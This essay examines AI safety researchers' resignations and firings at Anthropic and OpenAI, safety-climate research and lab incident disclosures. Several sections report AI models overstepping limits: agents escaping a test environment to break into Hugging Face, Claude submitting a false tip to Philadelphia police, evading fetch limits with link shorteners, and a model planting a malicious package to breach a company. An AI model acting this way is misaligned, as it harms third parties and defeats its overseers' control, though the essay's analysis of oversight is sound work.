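Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned in February 2026 and planned to study poetry. In *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, Landymore called Sharma's farewell letter to colleagues "painfully devoid of specifics". Sharma wrote that the world was in peril from a series of connected crises, that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, and that employees constantly faced pressure to set aside what matters most.

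Those words could describe a serious safety failure or the frustrations of any large company. Sharma had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and may have known things he couldn't reveal, but readers can't infer a particular lapse from the letter. Zoë Hitzig's resignation from OpenAI on the same day was easier to assess. According to HeraldNet, she wrote in a newspaper essay that she no longer believed the company wanted to support her research on two dangers: AI that manipulates people who use it for free, and AI that benefits only those who can pay.

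Coxon's resignation in September reached far more people. His announcement had more than 115 million views within about a day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his first shares would have vested. This makes it hard to accuse him of promoting the company to enrich himself, though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

*A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces the researcher's full post. He wrote that people at OpenAI keep building because they are complacent, and people at Anthropic because they distrust their rivals. He thought the labs could agree on a slower pace and that the world might need a temporary ban on making models more capable.

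Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected that it would, because he thought any company under pressure to race would eventually have to do so. His charge that neither company was acting responsibly was therefore a judgement about the race. He also had only four months to see how Anthropic behaved when a precaution threatened a launch.

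David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). In an essay published in The Atlantic on October 3, he wrote that OpenAI released systems, looked for problems and then improved its safeguards. He argued that this method guarantees periodic failures, which grow as the systems become more powerful.

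His main example was a publicly known incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) also quotes him as saying that he never met a colleague there with experience of making aircraft fly safely or keeping nuclear reactors from melting down. OpenAI could rebut that claim by naming such employees, which makes it more useful to outsiders than a general warning.

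OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that the company had recently done both, cancelling its latest model because of safety problems found in testing and stopping training on its most advanced ones. These costly precautions came before Robinson's essay, so his criticism can't have caused them. They also don't contradict his complaint, which was that OpenAI finds problems late, not that it ignores them.

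Sharma, Coxon and Robinson all chose to leave, but for different reasons. Sharma's letter reads as a personal reckoning. Coxon objected to the race, and Robinson to the way his employer managed danger. Zarkesh, who left Anthropic earlier in the year, came to object to the company's reasons for racing. A count of safety resignations would treat these departures as the same, although a lab would have to do something different to satisfy each person.

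### Agreeing in public and staying

When Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone, he also defended his employer. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as writing that Anthropic "is trying its best" but is not clearly on track to solve alignment for superintelligence. In Stanciuc's view, Hubinger had accepted fear of less careful rivals as a good enough reason to keep working, and Coxon had rejected it.

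Hubinger's statement is an unusually open use of voice. Few companies would welcome a senior employee publicly admitting that the company had no plan for the problem he was in charge of. He also seems to have meant it. Joe Benton, whom Hubinger had managed at Anthropic, wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that Hubinger had worked on these problems for almost a decade, since long before there was money in language models.

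It could also be the kind of dissent Thomson described, which everyone hears and nobody acts on. Spotting Anthropic's safety mistakes was already one of the core responsibilities of Hubinger's team, so he had invited readers of *evhub's shortform*, his thread on the forum LessWrong, to suggest what the company should do differently. He added that telling Anthropic to shut down was allowed but not very useful, since he had heard it before. One commenter praised the team's work but doubted that it would challenge the core beliefs behind the company's strategy.

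The decisions that followed fit either reading. Within a week of Hubinger's post, Amodei called for a slower pace and promised to host embedded evaluators. Anthropic's training delay and staff transfers in November come closest to addressing Hubinger's complaint. But a plan as detailed as Amodei's probably took more than a few days to prepare. The Hugging Face attack, the July letter from lab employees and the huge audience for Coxon's post also added pressure for such steps.

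So Hubinger may have influenced Anthropic, perhaps more through years of private argument than through one post. Outsiders would learn more if he said what would make him leave. Hirschman thought that leaders listen more closely to people who might leave, and a critic who will stay whatever happens gives them little reason to change.

Safety researchers at OpenAI fared much worse that autumn. By October 1 the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) notes that all three had been posting regularly about AI safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the evaluation group that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

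Balesni believes OpenAI fired the researchers for putting safety before the company's near-term interests. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI answered that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found breaches of clear policies. OpenAI gave no further details, so outsiders can't judge who is right. A lab does need to keep some information secret, including for safety reasons.

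Even if the dismissals were justified, they may discourage other employees from speaking up. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three warned that the way the company talked about their dismissal had chilled a culture of open disagreement. A researcher who doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong may decide to tell outside evaluators as little as possible. The company would then lose warnings it would have wanted to hear.

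### Loyalty across company lines

OpenAI's staff supported their own company in November 2023. In February 2026, some of them joined Google employees in signing an open letter that backed a rival, Anthropic, in its dispute with the Pentagon over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

The signers argued that the government was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", in a passage Manton Reece copied to his blog. This would work only if staff at each company didn't know where the others stood, so the signers set out to tell them. Suppose each of three labs would refuse the government's terms if it expected the other two to refuse, but would accept if it expected either of them to accept. All three may then accept, even though all would have preferred to refuse. A public letter can help by changing what each lab expects of the others.

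The letter did not achieve this, since OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon. Employees can state a position without being able to commit their leaders to it.

It is still good evidence of loyalty to a cause. The signers' employers stood to win the business that Anthropic was losing, and some signers owned shares that might have gained value as a result. The cause was not quite the safety mission, since people can oppose mass surveillance without fearing an AI catastrophe. The July letter on slowing AI addressed that fear more directly. According to Nolan, it had more than 1,300 signatures by September, from several competing labs.

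AI researchers may feel at one with researchers at rival labs, where many of them have worked or have friends, as the Libyan fighters did with men in other battalions. That bond would help labs agree on a common pace and make their staff less likely to believe that only their own colleagues can be trusted.

### Whether worried people should leave

A month after Coxon resigned, Yoshua Bengio, one of the field's most cited scientists, asked others to do the same. He addressed *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work, which helped create modern AI. He admitted that he too had once believed what he needed to in order to keep doing work he loved.

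Bengio accepts that there are real reasons to stay at the companies, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thinks safety work there is not slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the arguments that America must get to self-improving AI before China and that one American company must get there before another, because he thinks none of them is ready to build it safely. He offers LawZero, the nonprofit he founded, as an alternative. It has more than $200 million in new funding from Canada and Germany and needs staff, so his appeal is partly an effort to recruit.

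The example of the Nigerian railways suggests the obvious reply to Bengio's call, which is that the people who answer it will be the ones most likely to object to a dangerous launch. If a lab has 800 people doing capability work and 200 doing safety work, and 2 percent of the first group and a quarter of the second leave, it loses 16 capability researchers and 50 safety researchers. The lab will be hardly any slower and may be much less careful.

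That reply assumes that safety staff mainly restrain the lab. If their work mostly makes models easier to sell, as training from human feedback did, losing them could slow the company more than we would expect from the numbers. The effect also depends on what the 50 do next. Benton went to METR because he thought the public would not demand restraint while it couldn't see what the labs were doing. He left so that he could speak up more effectively, and an evaluator with access to several companies might do more than another safety researcher inside any one of them.

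Staying is useful only if those who stay object, and there are reasons to doubt that many will. Coxon told *Time*, in a passage Bengio quotes, that former colleagues had accepted the race and thought the best they could do was "put their head down" and make their own work as safe as possible. Robinson wondered whether he should have stayed and fought, but wrote that he and his colleagues were sprinting so hard they seldom had time even to consider big changes. One of Hubinger's commenters on LessWrong worried that a workplace influences people in ways they can't easily notice, even when they are trying to do right.

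The answer probably differs from person to person. Bengio's case is strongest for a capability researcher who fears the race, because staying quiet and speeding it up does little good. It is weaker for someone who can stop a launch, or whom evaluators rely on to interpret test results. Security officers kept Rotblat from explaining why he left Los Alamos, but a public resignation today at least starts an argument, as Coxon's did.

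Bengio and his critics both treat leaving and staying as individual choices, but in 2023 OpenAI staff combined the two. They stayed in their jobs and threatened to leave together unless the board met specific demands. Employees at several labs could make a similar threat about safety, for example to stop work if their company began recursive self-improvement without an outside review. This would be harder to organise than the 2023 letter. Microsoft had jobs waiting for everyone who signed that letter, and signing also protected the value of employees' shares, which a threat to halt the race would put at risk.

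## What turns belief into safe practice

AI researchers have to decide whether to stop and report something odd in a test log on a busy afternoon far more often than they have to decide whether to threaten to leave their lab over a launch. Miners, nurses and rocket engineers face similar reporting decisions, and researchers have spent decades studying why people who care about safety do or don't act on that concern.

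### What workers think their managers reward

*Safety climate* is what workers believe their organisation really values and rewards when safety and speed conflict. If a factory puts up safety posters but its managers praise whoever keeps the line running, workers learn more from the praise. A lab could have a strong safety mission and a poor safety climate if its staff fear a catastrophe but have noticed that people who delay launches don't get promoted.

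*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) combined 90 studies of workplaces, including coal mines, hospitals and offshore oil platforms. It compared safety climate with workers' knowledge of safety and with *safety motivation*, their willingness to make an effort to work safely.

| | Correlation with safe behaviour | Correlation with accidents and injuries |
|---|---|---|
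| Safety knowledge | .61 | −.11 |
| Safety motivation | .57 | −.20 |
| Safety climate, as each worker sees it | .49 | −.14 |
| Safety climate, as the work group sees it | .51 | −.39 |

The −.11 could easily be due to chance, and the −.20 comes from only two studies. With a correlation of −.39, about 63 of every 100 groups with a better than average climate would also have fewer accidents than average. The correlation was stronger (−.46) for one part of climate, the practices a group works under for training, selecting and rewarding people, but that figure comes from only three studies.

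Among individuals, motivation had a slightly stronger link with accidents than climate did. Climate looks far more important in the last row, but that row compares groups, while the other rows mostly compare individuals. Accidents are rare, so one person's record over a year is mostly luck, while a group's record depends less on luck.

Christian and colleagues also tested a model in which a good safety climate makes workers more motivated and better informed, which makes them behave more safely, which reduces accidents. Motivation has an effect of .52 on safe behaviour, and safe behaviour has an effect of −.31 on accidents, so the effect of motivation on accidents is .52 × −.31, or about −.16. A belief that AI is dangerous would affect accidents even less directly, because a researcher who holds it may still have little motivation to fill in an incident form. If the belief had an effect of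 .5 on that motivation, its effect on accidents would be only about −.08.

Only 12 of the 90 studies followed workers over time, so some groups may have rated their climate highly because they had been lucky with accidents. In the studies of individuals, workers' own accounts supplied 92 percent of the measures of behaviour and accidents. People who want to look careful might exaggerate both their own caution and their employer's. For accidents, however, self-reports seem to understate the link with climate. Group climate correlated at −.42 with accidents in medical and official records, but at only −.21 with accidents that workers reported to researchers, though the second figure comes from just two studies.

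Fear may explain the difference. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (2016) cites a US government audit suggesting that up to two-thirds of workplace injuries go unreported, partly because workers fear being disciplined or losing a bonus. If workers in the worst climates hide the most injuries, their workplaces will look safer than they are.

A lab that chooses its staff carefully still can't ignore its safety climate. In *A meta-analysis of personality and workplace safety*, Beus, Dhanani and McCord found that climate accounted for most of the variation they could explain in safe behaviour, although personality accounted for a substantial part. Christian and colleagues found that a group's climate was more strongly linked with voluntary acts, such as speaking up or helping a colleague (.59), than with obeying rules (.40). The difference is uncertain, but it matters for AI labs because their staff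 will often meet dangers that no rule covers.

### How careful engineers got used to a fault

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked past two rubber rings that were supposed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had known for years that gas was damaging the rings. In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan asked why people who cared about the astronauts had kept launching.

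Vaughan concluded that the engineers had come to accept the damage to the shuttle's rubber rings through a series of steps that each seemed reasonable. The design was supposed to keep gas from ever reaching the rings. When engineers found a scorched ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they traced the damage to holes in the putty that shielded the joint. They tested rings with more rubber cut away than the gas had burned, and these still sealed. They also counted on the second ring as a backup. No one reported the damage at the top-level review before the next flight. After more damage in 1984, engineers explained their reasoning at such a review, and NASA kept flying. When later flights came back with worse damage, the engineers judged it against the damage they had already accepted. Vaughan called this process the *normalization of deviance*. In her account, people followed the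 rules, which allowed them to fly with a known risk if they could justify it in writing.

The night before the Challenger launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch. NASA managers objected that gas had also leaked past an O-ring on a warm day. Thiokol's managers conferred privately and withdrew the advice.

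The engineers had a stronger case than the one they presented, because they had looked mainly at flights with damaged rings. The danger of cold weather became obvious when the presidential commission that investigated the accident looked at all the flights, including those without damage. Damage had occurred on 3 of the 20 flights at 66 degrees or above, and on all 4 at 63 degrees or below.

Roger Boisjoly, one of Thiokol's engineers, had not got used to the fault, and six months earlier he had warned his managers that a failure could cost lives. The commission also gave a less innocent reason for the managers' reversal, their wish to accommodate a major customer. Vaughan's account explains the years of gradual acceptance more convincingly than it explains that last night.

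A lab could go through similar steps when its models work around restrictions in tests. The first case alarms everyone, but by the twentieth, staff have a name for the behaviour, a form for recording it and a long list of times it did no harm.

### Why better teams can record more mistakes

Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations, expected hospital units with better teamwork to make fewer drug errors. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises her 1996 study of eight units in two teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient days, depending on the unit.

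The researcher was surprised to find that units that rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly had more recorded errors, with a correlation of .74. The pattern remained after she adjusted for how ill the patients were.

Edmondson suspected that the well-led units were simply more willing to report mistakes. A second researcher, who had not seen the error figures, ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes, and his ranking closely matched the error rates in all but one unit. Coaching also correlated at .79 with errors that investigators knew about only from staff reports, but its correlation with errors that also appeared in the charts was much weaker and uncertain (.31). In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial".

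Eight units is a very small sample, and Edmondson acknowledged that she could not separate the errors people made from the errors they reported. The study can't establish that the open units were safer for patients, but it does show that a count of reported errors is a poor measure of safety.

The number of incidents a lab publishes doesn't show how safe it is. Suppose one lab has 20 incidents in a year and publishes 15, while another has 50 and publishes 5. The first lab looks three times as dangerous, though it had fewer than half as many incidents. But a lab with 100 incidents might also publish 15, so a long list doesn't prove that a lab is safe. Readers learn more from whether the list includes minor incidents, whether the lab found its incidents before outsiders did, and whether the same fault keeps coming back.

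People also need time to report problems. Anita Tucker and Edmondson later studied how nurses in nine hospitals handled obstacles such as missing supplies, which came up about once an hour. The nurses were experienced and dedicated, and their hospitals had a reputation for good nursing. Yet 93 percent of the time they found a quick fix and told nobody who might have prevented the problem from recurring. They were barely keeping up with their patients, and they saw asking for help as a weakness. Robinson described a similar workplace at OpenAI when he complained that he and his colleagues were sprinting too hard to consider big changes.

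### Claude's actions on real websites

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed four kinds of misbehaviour by Claude:

- It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted sensitive forms on real websites.
- It got around a token or fee that restricted access to data.
- It used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

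Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude could not complete a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

In one case, on July 18, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to think up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in a form saying it might have information about a case. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), the police later found that the tip had been marked as spam and had never reached investigators.

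The police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7 (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). They said it took two months to detect and report the tip and called that delay unacceptable, but it actually took 81 days. Some of that time may have been spent finding the form and some deciding what to do about it, and a lab would need different remedies for each.

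Anthropic described the real-world impact of these cases as minimal, which seems fair. But in Philadelphia the impact was minimal because of a spam filter. Several shuttle flights also landed safely with scorched O-rings before an O-ring failure destroyed Challenger, so a lack of harm is weak evidence that a practice is safe.

In response to the behaviour, Anthropic is changing Claude's training and has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. According to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, access will stay off until the company has confirmed its security and monitoring measures. The drawback is that tests without the live web are less realistic.

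More serious incidents had come to light that July, when Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. In the case that most worries Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. SecurityWeek reports that fifteen outside parties installed it and that the model used it to get into a security company's systems.

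Anthropic found three of these break-ins by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed some transcripts, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In August, while collecting material for METR, the outside evaluators, staff came across the missed transcripts and found a fourth break-in, which had happened in January. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Preparing for an outside investigation had uncovered an incident that Anthropic had missed for about seven months.

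Anthropic was less careful in how it explained the break-ins. Mowshowitz reprints Calvin's complaint that the company told Congress in a letter that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from the letter, and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better. The misconfiguration was real, as were the holes in the shuttle's putty, but an explanation that points to one fixable fault makes it easier to carry on.

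OpenAI has made comparable disclosures. In July it revealed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and in September it published six reports of what it called "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in its models. Google DeepMind and Meta do not seem to have published anything similar. Their models may misbehave less, or the companies may look for problems less thoroughly or publish less of what they find. Edmondson's study is a good reason not to assume that companies that disclose less have safer models.

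Anthropic's disclosures are good evidence that it looks for incidents and reports them, including some that were embarrassing and minor. They are weaker evidence that it has fewer incidents than other labs. It also had to tell the organisations whose systems its models had entered, so some of these incidents might have become public anyway.

### Arrangements that do not depend on belief

Some precautions, such as automatic stops, work even if nobody feels strongly about safety that day. In August Anthropic described a new classifier that checks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. It probably would not have caught the Philadelphia tip, because that task was supposed to use the web.

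Many dangerous workplaces give every worker the authority to stop a job. This was the policy on the Deepwater Horizon, the oil rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, killing 11 people. The crew misread a pressure test that should have warned them, and nobody stopped the job. The national commission on the disaster cited a survey from a few weeks before the explosion, in which 46 percent of crew members thought that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. People are unlikely to use their authority to stop work if they expect to be punished for it, and they can't use it against a danger they haven't recognised.

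Reporting deadlines make disclosure depend less on a person's courage. California's SB 53 gives large AI developers 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. But the law defines such incidents mainly by death, injury or catastrophic risk, so a false tip in a spam folder would not count. The 15 days also start when the developer discovers the incident, so a lab that seldom searches its logs will have fewer incidents to report. In American aviation, pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, which gives them a reason to come forward even if they feel no duty to.

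The best evidence that outside checks reduce harm comes from ordinary workplaces. In 2012 David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 Californian workplaces that safety inspectors had chosen at random with 409 similar ones they had not. Injuries fell by 9.4 percent more in the inspected workplaces. Because the choice was random, the difference was not a selection effect.

Outside auditors can fail if the company they audit chooses and pays them. In Gujarat, India, Esther Duflo and colleagues found that auditors hired by factories routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. In a two-year experiment, they assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited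 cut their pollution.

The Gujarat results bear directly on the White House accord of September 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start before they know what standards to apply. The commitments are voluntary, and the companies will hire the auditors themselves, as Gujarat's factories did. An auditor who needs a lab's approval to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, though it is too early to know whether the auditors will find anything.

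The accord's safety teams will need both staff and influence over launches. NASA had safety offices in 1986, but the Challenger commission found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the discussion the night before the launch. OpenAI already had safety teams when Robinson complained that the company found problems too late. A useful minimum standard would specify which decisions a safety team must be present for, what it can block and who can overrule it.

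### Whether believers follow the rules

If people follow a procedure only because someone might check, they may stop when nobody is looking. People who believe in the safety mission might follow it more faithfully, or they might decide it is meant for people who care less.

A hospital handwashing experiment gives some support to the first possibility. In 2011 Adam Grant and David Hofmann put different signs above soap and gel dispensers. Signs telling staff that clean hands would protect them from disease had no effect, but signs saying that clean hands would protect patients raised the use of soap and gel by about a third. Staff who already knew the rule followed it more often when reminded whom it protected, which fits Hoover Green's view that fighters need to understand the reasons for restraint. The experiment also suggests that people may discount a danger to themselves more readily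 than a danger to those in their care.

Handwashing never conflicts with protecting patients, but a researcher who thinks that staying ahead of rivals keeps the world safe may see a two-week wait for auditors as a danger in itself. That researcher could skip the audit out of conviction, while a colleague who is there for the pay would wait. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how often committed and uncommitted staff at AI labs follow the same rule.

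The break-ins by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models happened during safety tests, which suggests that safety work is one place where exemptions are likely. Anthropic ran its tests without the safeguards against hacking that its released models have, for the good reason that safeguards would hide what a model can do. But people doing safety work may also find it hard to think of that work as a source of danger. A lab could check for this by comparing how often its safety teams and its product teams skip the same required step.
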